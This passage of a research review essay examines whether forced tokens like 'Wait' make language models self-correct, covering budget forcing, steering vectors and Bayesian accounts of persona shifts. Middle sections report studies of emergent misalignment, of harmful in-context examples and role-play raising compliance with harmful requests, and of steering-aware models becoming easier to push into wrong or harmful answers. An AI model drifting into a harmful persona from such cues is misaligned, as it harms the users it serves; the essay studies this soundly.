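Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, argue that a model's readiness to correct a claim depends on the role the claim appears under, and that "Wait" is incidental. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work, either as it stood or with the claim repeated under another role, such as a user message or a block of stored memory. In ten of twelve settings, the best of these other roles significantly increased how often models explicitly pointed out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Adding "Wait" to the user message made little difference or reduced the benefit. But the claim was already easier to challenge in the user's turn, and they didn't test forcing "Wait" into the model's own turn, as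 Tsui did.

Their scoring raises a harder problem because many models worked out the right answer without mentioning the planted error, and changing the role made little difference to final answers. This suggests that some apparent failures to self-correct are only failures to mention the error. Tsui's results are less open to this objection because they are based on final answers. The result of another test by Chen and colleagues looks much like Tsui's blind spot. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false value from its own reasoning in its final answer about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the value was presented under an outside role.

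Newer models also respond to who supposedly wrote a text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judge models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors grow during generation. They treat the model as a chain of internal states h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance in one state affects the next, and the product F of these matrices describes its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying F repeatedly makes any disturbance die away if ρ is below 1, and makes some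 disturbances grow if ρ is above 1.

Their main theorem states that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. The idea is that an error in the model's own text grows until the model is at least as confident in the mistaken continuation as in the correct one. A second theorem concerns correction words. It measures the strength κ of a word by how much it changes the internal state relative to the state's size, and says that the word works if and only if

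κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ at about 0.243 for "Wait", well above the threshold of about 0.026 when ρ is 0.95. They present this as recovering Tsui's 89.3% reduction.

The theory uses standard matrix algebra to describe how disturbances grow and fade, but it mostly assumes that this behaviour is connected to self-correction. The proof of the main theorem sends an error in the model's turn through F, but treats an error in the user's turn as fixed input. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed input and pass through the same network. The theory also assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, updates are added this way from layer to layer rather than from token to token.

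The threshold falls to zero at ρ = 1, and Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that it is vacuous for ρ ≥ 1, which is where their main theorem places the blind spot. The calculation uses ρ = 0.95, so by that theorem it describes a model that shouldn't have a blind spot. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the proof, they derive that κ must be below the threshold, then reverse the inequality with only a brief verbal argument.

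Their experiments don't fix this problem. The main results give a blind spot of 64.5% without any correction method, the same as Tsui's average over 14 models, but the figures for their own four language models average about 36%. The theory doesn't yet explain why "Wait" works, though it is reasonable to study whether errors grow during generation.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, rather than errors the tested models made themselves. Planting errors lets Tsui show that a model has the relevant knowledge, but not how often a model has that knowledge when it makes a real mistake.

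Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual answers. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here, because the sample includes only uncorrected errors and accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero. When Tsui showed each model its own errors in a user's message, it corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the data. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to correct, since it might have that knowledge and still fail to use it when the error is in the user's turn.

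Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 65.2% of the school maths errors planted in the user's turn, but only about 10% of its own errors in one of the natural sets. This is probably because a planted error can appear in a problem the model finds easy, while its own errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. A forced word can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The experiment shows that models fail to use some of what they know, but most of their natural errors may still come from not knowing enough.

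*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* supports the same conclusion. With planted errors and an added "Wait", 231 of 240 combinations of base model and task produced at least one corrected answer, compared with only 154 when the errors were the models' own. A single correction is a low threshold in both cases. The set of the models' own errors was also especially hard, because it included only questions that every version of a model of a given size had got wrong.

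### What training to reason adds

If base models already have the abilities needed for reasoning, training them to reason should mainly teach them when to use those abilities. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights.

They compared nine reasoning models with the base models behind them. First they used a small neural network to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's text into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model behave in that way. Then they ran the two models together. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The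 measure of success was how much of the gap between the two models this hybrid closed:

recovered share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

For the largest pair trained purely by reinforcement learning, the base model solved 69.5% of the school maths problems, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. On harder problems, it recovered 50% to 60%. The average across all four such pairs and three maths tests was roughly 76%, although the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The improvement depended on using the right behaviour, since in two of these pairs, choosing the behaviour at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base model.

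The hybrids recovered far less of the gap, about 11%, for models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's text, and almost none for the two smallest of these. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ways of reasoning. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for the imitating models.

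This complicates Tsui's fine-tuning result, because the 5,306 traces came from reasoning models, and learning from them is a form of imitation. Even so, brief training on mostly non-mathematical text seems more likely to have revived a habit the model already had than to have taught it new mathematics.

Reinforcement learning probably adds some abilities as well as bringing out old ones. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training added 29 school maths problems to those a small maths model solved. The untrained version solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, so none of the solutions was entirely new. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was absent early in training and clear by the end.

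The hybrid models also had a trained reasoning model running beside the base model the whole time to set the timing, which a forced word cannot do. In Tsui's experiments, the experimenter set the timing, knowing there was an error and putting "Wait" directly after it.

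## The view that a forced prefix shifts the model's state, as steering does

Venhoff and colleagues improved base models' reasoning by adding steering vectors to their activations, without adding any text. Text also changes a model's activations, so a forced prefix might work in much the same way. On this view, the prefix changes what the model's state represents about the situation, such as what kind of conversation this is or what sort of character is speaking. Whatever the model writes next, on any topic, then depends on that changed state.

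Training a model to predict text gives us good reason to expect a forced prefix to shift its state. Authors are fairly consistent, so someone who gets a simple sum wrong on page one is more likely than average to misspell a word on page two. To predict text well, a model has to use early passages to estimate what the author is like, and forced words would feed into the same estimate. A model forced to approve a wrong sum might then be lax about spelling too, because its state now represents a careless assistant. If the prefix only selected a continuation or triggered a re-check, we would have no reason to expect it to affect an unrelated request later in the conversation.

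### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the most precise version of this idea. They treat a model as if it were estimating whether a concept c applies, for example that it is playing a narcissist, against the alternative c′ that it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a text x on the odds:

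P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how likely the concept was before the text. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under the two alternatives. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of prior and evidence.

Context supplies the evidence. Each example answer that fits a narcissist makes that character more likely, though later examples add less than earlier ones. Steering acts on the prior, since it adds the same amount whatever the text contains. This follows if the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations and a linear classifier can read it from them. Moving the activations m steps along that direction then raises the log-odds in proportion to m. With N examples, the full formula is

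log-odds of c = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

Here b is the starting log-odds, a is the strength of steering, γ is the strength of the examples, and α determines how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. The function σ turns the log-odds into a probability.

This formula predicts sudden shifts. When the log-odds are far from zero, σ is nearly flat, so extra examples barely change behaviour. Near zero it is steep, and a few more examples can reverse the model's usual answer. The crossover comes where the log-odds equal zero, at

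N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Steering towards the concept should therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs before it adopts the character.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed models up to 128 answers in character, steered them at various strengths, and asked the models whether they would say a given statement. They fitted the four constants to part of the data, then used them to predict the answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted crossover points matched the real ones about as well. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, although that model took on the personas after only a few examples.

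The high correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because an S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants can fit most data that rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths that the researchers had used for fitting. The more informative result is that a single value of *a* worked at every context length, meaning that the effects of steering and evidence add. The fit is to averages over 100 random sets of examples, not to single conversations, and it fails under very strong steering, where answers drift towards chance. The experiment also doesn't test whether the effect spreads across topics, because the questions concerned the same persona as the examples.

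### A close case and a lopsided one

Bayes' rule applies to any text, so it covers a forced prefix as well as a set of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless assistant is five times as likely as a careful one to open with a certain phrase. Forcing that phrase multiplies the odds that the assistant is careless by 5, which adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the log-odds.

In a close case, the probability of "careless" starts at 40%, so the log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The prefix raises them to 1.20, a probability of 77%, so the careless character goes from less likely to clearly more likely. In a lopsided case, the probability starts at 0.1% and the log-odds at −6.91. The same prefix raises them to −5.30, or about 0.5%. The odds grow fivefold in both cases, but in the lopsided one hardly any answers would change.

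Steering can bring the lopsided case close to balance. Adding 5.3 to the log-odds raises the probability from 0.1% to about 17%, and adding the prefix as well raises it to 50%. The prefix adds 33 percentage points after steering but less than half a point on its own. A prefix that fails in ordinary tests could still matter when something else, such as a long conversation, has already moved the model towards balance.

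A few random tokens can strongly affect a real model's answers when its behaviour is already mixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. After this training, the models sometimes give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, in 200 different versions, and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Scores for the same question spread over 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. The spread across all 200 versions is larger than the effect of a typical version, and the tokens were in the user's turn, not the model's.

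Under Bayes' rule, a forced prefix might also be weaker evidence about the character than its wording suggests, because the likelihood ratio applies only if the character wrote the words. Suppose a careless assistant opens with a certain phrase half the time and a careful one does so once in 1,000 answers, a ratio of 500. If there is also a 10% chance that someone else inserted the opening, and that person would choose this phrase half the time, the ratio falls to (0.05 + 0.45) / (0.05 + 0.0009), or about 10. A model with some prefill awareness might discount forced words in this way, though Bigelow and colleagues didn't test that.

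### Does the shift spread across topics?

Li and colleagues tested whether harmful behaviour spreads within a conversation. They showed four ordinary models eight harmful answers to general questions, then gave them 2,000 unrelated prompts from real chats. The models' answers averaged 17.5 out of 100 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning the same models on insecure code gave 27.7, and a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling them to be evil gave 49.9.

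Harmful examples can thus affect how a model answers unrelated questions. But eight complete answers are far more text than a tiny prefix, and these were openly malicious on several subjects, so they pointed to a generally harmful character much more clearly than "Sure" could. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that forces only an opening phrase in one answer and then measures behaviour on unrelated topics. The claim that a tiny prefix shifts the model's state therefore depends on less direct evidence that models have a general state of this kind and that text can change it.

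*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data affect the same small set of activation directions, which the model already has before fine-tuning. Adding these directions to the activations of a model without the harmful training made it broadly misaligned. The misalignment rate rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

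Li and colleagues found that such directions don't always transfer between models. They took a misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. This suggests that bad examples don't all shift a model along a single "misaligned" direction, though the two datasets could still push a model different ways within a shared set of several directions.

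Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that ordinary text can also move a model along a general direction. They recorded three models' activations as the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant persona. The researchers then gave the models a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of this axis, the more often the models complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Limiting how far the activations could move along the axis cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, so position on the axis also has a causal effect.

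Correlations of that size account for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The content of the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The role instruction was still in the text during the second turn, so the models may have been following it directly. A forced prefix also stays in the text, so the same problem would arise there.

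### Self-description and behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues measured whether a model says it would make a statement, which may not match what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for this mismatch in 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompts described either an agreeable character or one with strong self-control. The models then filled in personality questionnaires and took a behavioural test. The test for agreeableness was whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, and the test for self-control was a card game that measures risk-taking.

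The researchers used regression coefficients to measure how well each score predicted whether a model had received the persona. A coefficient near zero means the score was no help in predicting this. For agreeableness, the coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4 for questionnaire scores, but between −0.05 and 0.32 for giving in to the user. For self-control, they were between 2.2 and 2.9 for the questionnaire and between −0.14 and 0.20 for the card game. The personas clearly changed how the models described themselves but had little effect on what they did.

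If a full description of a character does so little, a few forced words might do even less. But the expected links between traits and behaviour come from human psychology, and an agreeable assistant needn't give up its view of a moral dilemma. The models are also older and don't write out their reasoning. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the system prompt that told models to be evil did change their behaviour, perhaps because it bore directly on what they should write. Both results count against treating a changed self-description, including the yes-or-no answers that the belief formula predicts so well, as evidence of a general change.

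### Recovering from steering and detecting it

Steering does not always completely replace what a model's state represents about its situation, because a steered model can sometimes detect that its answer has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while pushing the activations at every token towards an unrelated concept, such as body positions. In 3.8% of trials, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of trials.

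The researchers also identified 26 internal features associated with these corrections. The features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in trials without a correction, and switching them off reduced restarts by a quarter. At least in these trials, the model's state seems to have contained some information that the answer was going wrong while the output was still off topic. That looks more like a change in output than a change in judgement, although the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring mechanism.

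McKenzie and colleagues then directly compared forced text with steering. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each steered answer from trials that had ended in a recovery, and forced the same model to continue from them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, versus about half under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering made it harder to restart or recover.

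Forced text may still be hard for the model to abandon. Even without steering, the model carried on without an explicit restart at least 86% of the time, although some of those answers may have returned to the topic without saying so. These prefixes were also much longer than "Sure" or "Wait".

Text can counteract steering as well. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic prefix of matched length, roughly as one would expect if the prefix and the steering vector pushed the same log-odds in opposite directions. Continuations after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet explain this extra improvement, which may come from the wording of the corrections or from some other mechanism that correcting engages.

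Reporting steering is different from resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to say whether they had been steered and towards what. Before training, none of the models detected more than 8.1% of cases. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5% of steering towards concepts that were new to it, named 71.2% of those concepts, and raised no false alarms.

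The trained models were nevertheless easier to steer. When researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their untrained versions did. This was partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training may also have weakened the models in general, since one of them complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a model that can detect a forced prefix will be free of its influence.

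### How a prefix differs from a steering vector

A prefix adds tokens to the text, and these affect later tokens only through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Steering changes the activations directly, usually at one layer and at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without an added instruction and measured the difference in activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering changes every token's activations equally. Steering worked better when they trained it to copy this uneven pattern.

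For a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention, adding a token and steering an existing one can have exactly the same effect. A head computes a weighted average of the values vⱼ that earlier tokens supply:

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the weight of token j. Suppose the last token of a prompt has weight 2 and value 1, and somebody adds a token with weight 1 and value 4. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers make the point.) Together the two tokens contribute 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 to the top of the fraction and 3 to the bottom. Changing the original token to weight 3 and value 2 would contribute the same amounts, with no token added.

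Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that a suitable steering vector can produce this match if the head's weights meet a certain condition. The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The vector also works less well for later tokens whose activations differ in certain ways from those it was built for. The proof therefore does not establish that every prefix is equivalent to some steering vector throughout a model.

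A prefix stays in the text for the rest of the conversation, while steering is normally applied at every token. But brief steering can also have a lasting effect. Zhu and Zhu steered models only at the last token of the prompt, or for a short span starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of continuous steering, and it could still affect the format of a final answer given after written reasoning. Later tokens can attend to the steered tokens, and the text written under their influence becomes part of the context.

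A forced prefix may have a weaker effect on later turns. In the long conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. Users' messages partly reflect what came earlier, so this doesn't rule out a lasting effect. But if a new message largely resets the model's position, a short prefix in an earlier answer is unlikely to affect an unrelated request.

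Steering can also reach states that no text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state will almost never exactly match one produced by a prompt, because the possible prompts form a countable set while activations lie in a continuous space. The theorem by itself shows little about behaviour, since it also applies to a push too small to change any output. The paper's experiments on small models are more informative. As a model was given more examples of compliance, up to 64, it refused less, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

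This is weaker evidence against the unified account from Bigelow and colleagues than Mishra and colleagues take it to be, because the account's belief formula requires only that examples and steering have the same kind of effect on the log-odds of one concept. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between complete activation vectors, which dozens of extra examples would change for many unrelated reasons. Similar behaviour can come from different internal changes, as when "Wait" corrected errors while barely moving the activations along Tsui's conversational-role direction. The comparison with steering is therefore reasonable for a prefix's effect on a particular tendency, but poor for what happens inside the model as a whole.

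Prompting is generally more reliable than steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked about equally well for broad and detailed targets. Steering could match or beat it on the broadest targets but fell well behind on specific ones, and its success varied more between domains such as personality and sentiment. The prompts tested were full instructions and examples, which give a model much more information than a forced opening does. A generic "Sure" usually failed in the tests by Struppek and colleagues, as one would expect if most requests were lopsided cases.

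## Does forcing "Wait" improve reasoning or only prolong it?

Tsui added "Wait" only after planted errors. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether the model's answer is wrong, so software that adds "Wait" must also add it after right answers. Adding it raises accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it abandons right ones. Each forced continuation also uses computation that might help more if used another way.

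### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in 2025 together with a reasoning model called s1. They made s1 by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with written reasoning from a Google model. Budget forcing itself needs no training. The software has a limit on the number of reasoning tokens and a limit on the number of forced continuations, and it follows three rules while the model generates:

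1. If the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning and some forced continuations are left, remove the marker, append "Wait" and let the model go on.
2. If no forced continuations are left, keep the marker and let the model answer.
3. If the reasoning reaches the token limit first, insert the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer with what it has.

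*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which restates the method, reports that s1's accuracy rose clearly with the amount of reasoning. It kept rising to some extent when the software stopped the model two, four or six times from finishing. This result was appealing because it seemed to reproduce, with very little training, the improvement in accuracy that OpenAI's o1 models showed when they reasoned for longer.

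### Cutting reasoning short and extending it

Such a curve can rise because "Wait" lifts the model above its usual accuracy, or because the token limit pushes the model below it and the model recovers as the limit loosens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of budget forcing separately and found that the limit accounts for most of the rise.

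Wu tested four models on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. As the token limits were progressively tightened, all four models produced the rising curve, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had none of s1's extra training. This happens because problems need solutions of different lengths, so each tighter limit cuts off a few more that the model would have finished correctly. The two Qwen chat models began to lose right answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they had originally needed. s1 could sometimes still answer correctly with only a third of its original output, probably because long reasoning is so repetitive.

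Extending the reasoning did much less. With up to seven forced continuations, s1's accuracy went up at the fourth and down at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Wu then added "Wait" once or twice to the complete answers of four other models, with these average results:

| Model | Accuracy without "Wait" | After one | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
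|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

These percentages come from very few answers. Three runs of 30 problems make 90 answers, so the largest improvement, from 15.6% to 18.9%, is a rise from 14 right answers to 17. (DeepSeek-V3 has only two runs, because Wu discarded one that was nonsense.)

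The last row is more informative because the model had 20 wrong answers out of 90 that it could have corrected. The model, R1-distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. After the first "Wait" it changed one answer, but its accuracy stayed the same, so it must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

Some of the text after "Wait" only looked like a re-check. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time. Wu found that models often opened with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then copied out the same solution, which makes the text a mimic in the terms used earlier. Wu tried making the sampling much more random, which reduced the repetition but ruined the accuracy of most of the models.

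Unlike in budget forcing, Wu added "Wait" after a finished response and sent the whole conversation back through the companies' interfaces, so some models may have started a new turn instead of continuing their reasoning. The test also had too few problems to detect an improvement of two or three points.

### Counting the answers that change

In a far larger experiment, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. They saved copies of the models during training and collected more than a million reasoning texts. They first examined changes of course that the models made unprompted. GPT-4o labelled a text as containing a shift only if it had both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan. About 6.3% of the texts met both criteria.

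Answers with a shift were rarely right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, 2.6% of them were right, against 16.4% of answers without a shift. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because about five-sixths of the shifts occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. On maths alone, 14.4% of answers with a shift were right, against 32.7% of those without, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model is probably more likely both to change its plan and to fail when its solution is going badly.

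Forcing the cue avoids this problem because the researchers decide when it appears. They had the model answer each question, then queried it again with the same settings and the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

This average hides a lot of movement in both directions. Let a be the accuracy before the cue, r the share of wrong answers that become right, and d the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

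accuracy after the cue = a · (1 − d) + (1 − a) · r.

There were 320,000 pairs of answers, from 500 problems, 20 saved copies of the model, four sampling temperatures and eight attempts at each. At 32.2% accuracy, about 103,100 of the original answers were right and 216,900 were wrong. After the cue, 50,574 answers had gone from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. So

r = 50,574 / 216,900 ≈ 23.3%, and d = 23,500 / 103,100 ≈ 22.8%.

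A right answer was about as likely to become wrong as a wrong answer was to become right. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If both rates equal f and the initial accuracy is a, accuracy changes by f · (1 − 2a). This change is zero for a model that starts out right half the time and negative for a more accurate one.

Still, a second attempt alone would not explain the gain. If the model had tried each problem again from scratch without the cue, its expected accuracy would have stayed at 32.2%, so about as many answers would have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With the cue, more than twice as many answers improved as got worse. On the crossword clues, however, 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse, which is close to what a second attempt without the cue would produce.

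But the model also lost nearly a quarter of its right answers, and a model that could tell right answers from wrong ones would mostly leave the right ones alone. A gain of this kind therefore isn't selective correction. The model changed at least 23% of its wrong answers, and perhaps many more, because the counts leave out wrong answers that became different wrong answers. It may therefore have changed wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones.

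The experiment also can't show that the expression of doubt caused the improvement. The cue includes an instruction to think step by step, and that instruction alone improved the models that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022. In a follow-up, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other ways of urging the model to reconsider, but they didn't test a neutral phrase or an uncued second attempt with the same amount of computation. When Chang and colleagues compared "Wait" with neutral symbols on planted errors, "Wait" had a large advantage in one small model and a slight one in another, so whether expressing doubt helps may well depend on the model.

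The same calculation for their other tests gives quite different rates:

| Model and task | Accuracy before the cue | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.5 points |

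The larger Qwen model was somewhat selective, being twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Llama was more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one, and the cue lowered its accuracy. The researchers tested these two models on only part of the data because of the cost, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the difference in direction between the models.

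The rates also suggest a limit on what repeating the cue can achieve. If r and d stayed the same with every further cue, accuracy would settle at r / (r + d), about 51% for the small Qwen model on maths and 37% for Llama. Individual answers would keep switching after accuracy had settled, much as s1 kept changing its answer to one problem. In practice, the rates probably fall with each repetition, as models start to copy their earlier answers.

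### Taking the word away

If reflection tokens are essential to good reasoning, preventing a model from writing them should lower its accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called NoWait. At every step, the method gives a large negative score to tokens such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "check", so the model almost never chooses them.

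Models trained by reinforcement learning still performed well without the words. QwQ-32B's score fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on the 2024 AIME, with reasoning 16% shorter, and rose from 66.7% to 68.0% on the 2025 AIME, with reasoning 31% shorter. Two other models gave similar results. These score differences mean little, since two percentage points are only three of the 150 answers from five runs of 30 problems. But the results do show that these models can manage without the words on maths, while reasoning at less length. Results were worse on some tasks with images, where one model lost more than 7 points on a hard test after its reasoning shrank by 60%.

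In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still checked its work when the words were banned. It discarded a false root and substituted its solution back into both equations, but it didn't announce each check with "Wait" or repeat the same algebra five times. The word seems to be one of several ways to start a re-check, and perhaps one that these models use too readily.

Smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, did much worse without the words, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the form of the reasoning they learned to imitate. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering a base model recovers little of what imitation teaches. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had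 32 billion, so size could explain part of the difference.

Skipping the reasoning altogether is far more harmful. Wang and colleagues also tried NoThink, an existing method that prompts a model to go straight to its answer. Qwen3-32B fell from 81.3% to 25.3% on the 2024 AIME, and QwQ-32B from 73.3% to 46.7%. QwQ-32B still wrote about 8,000 tokens per problem, so it hadn't really stopped reasoning. The NoThink runs also had a lower token limit than the others, which may have made the drop larger. Even so, written reasoning clearly matters much more to these models than the words that introduce a second look.

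Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) help explain why in *First Try Matters*. They took 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and used another model to find each point where the reasoning arrived at a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections led to the same answer again, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

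The 2% figure slightly understates how useful reflection is, because a model can't correct a first answer that is already right. If a model got 80% of its answers right at first and gained 3 points from reflection, it would have corrected a net 15% of its errors, which isn't trivial. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look would presumably be more useful.

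They then tested how reflection in the training data affects a model. They took reasoning that reached the right answer more than six times and cut it off at different points, from the first time it reached that answer to the sixth. They fine-tuned two chat models on each version, using the same number of tokens. Models trained on the versions with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the versions with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. So training on reflective text can improve a model's reasoning in ways other than teaching it to correct itself.

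Budget forcing adds "Wait" when the model is about to stop, and by then a reasoning model has usually confirmed its answer at least once. Any remaining errors are ones its own checks missed, so another check of the same kind is unlikely to find them.

### Training a better word

"Wait" was a sensible guess at a word that prompts reflection, but another token might work better. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained a replacement. They added one new token to the vocabularies of three small models distilled from R1. Its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, began as a copy of the one for "Wait". They then adjusted this embedding by reinforcement learning on maths problems, leaving all the model's weights frozen. Whenever the model tried to end its reasoning, the software inserted the new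 token instead.

These are the accuracies with up to three forced continuations:

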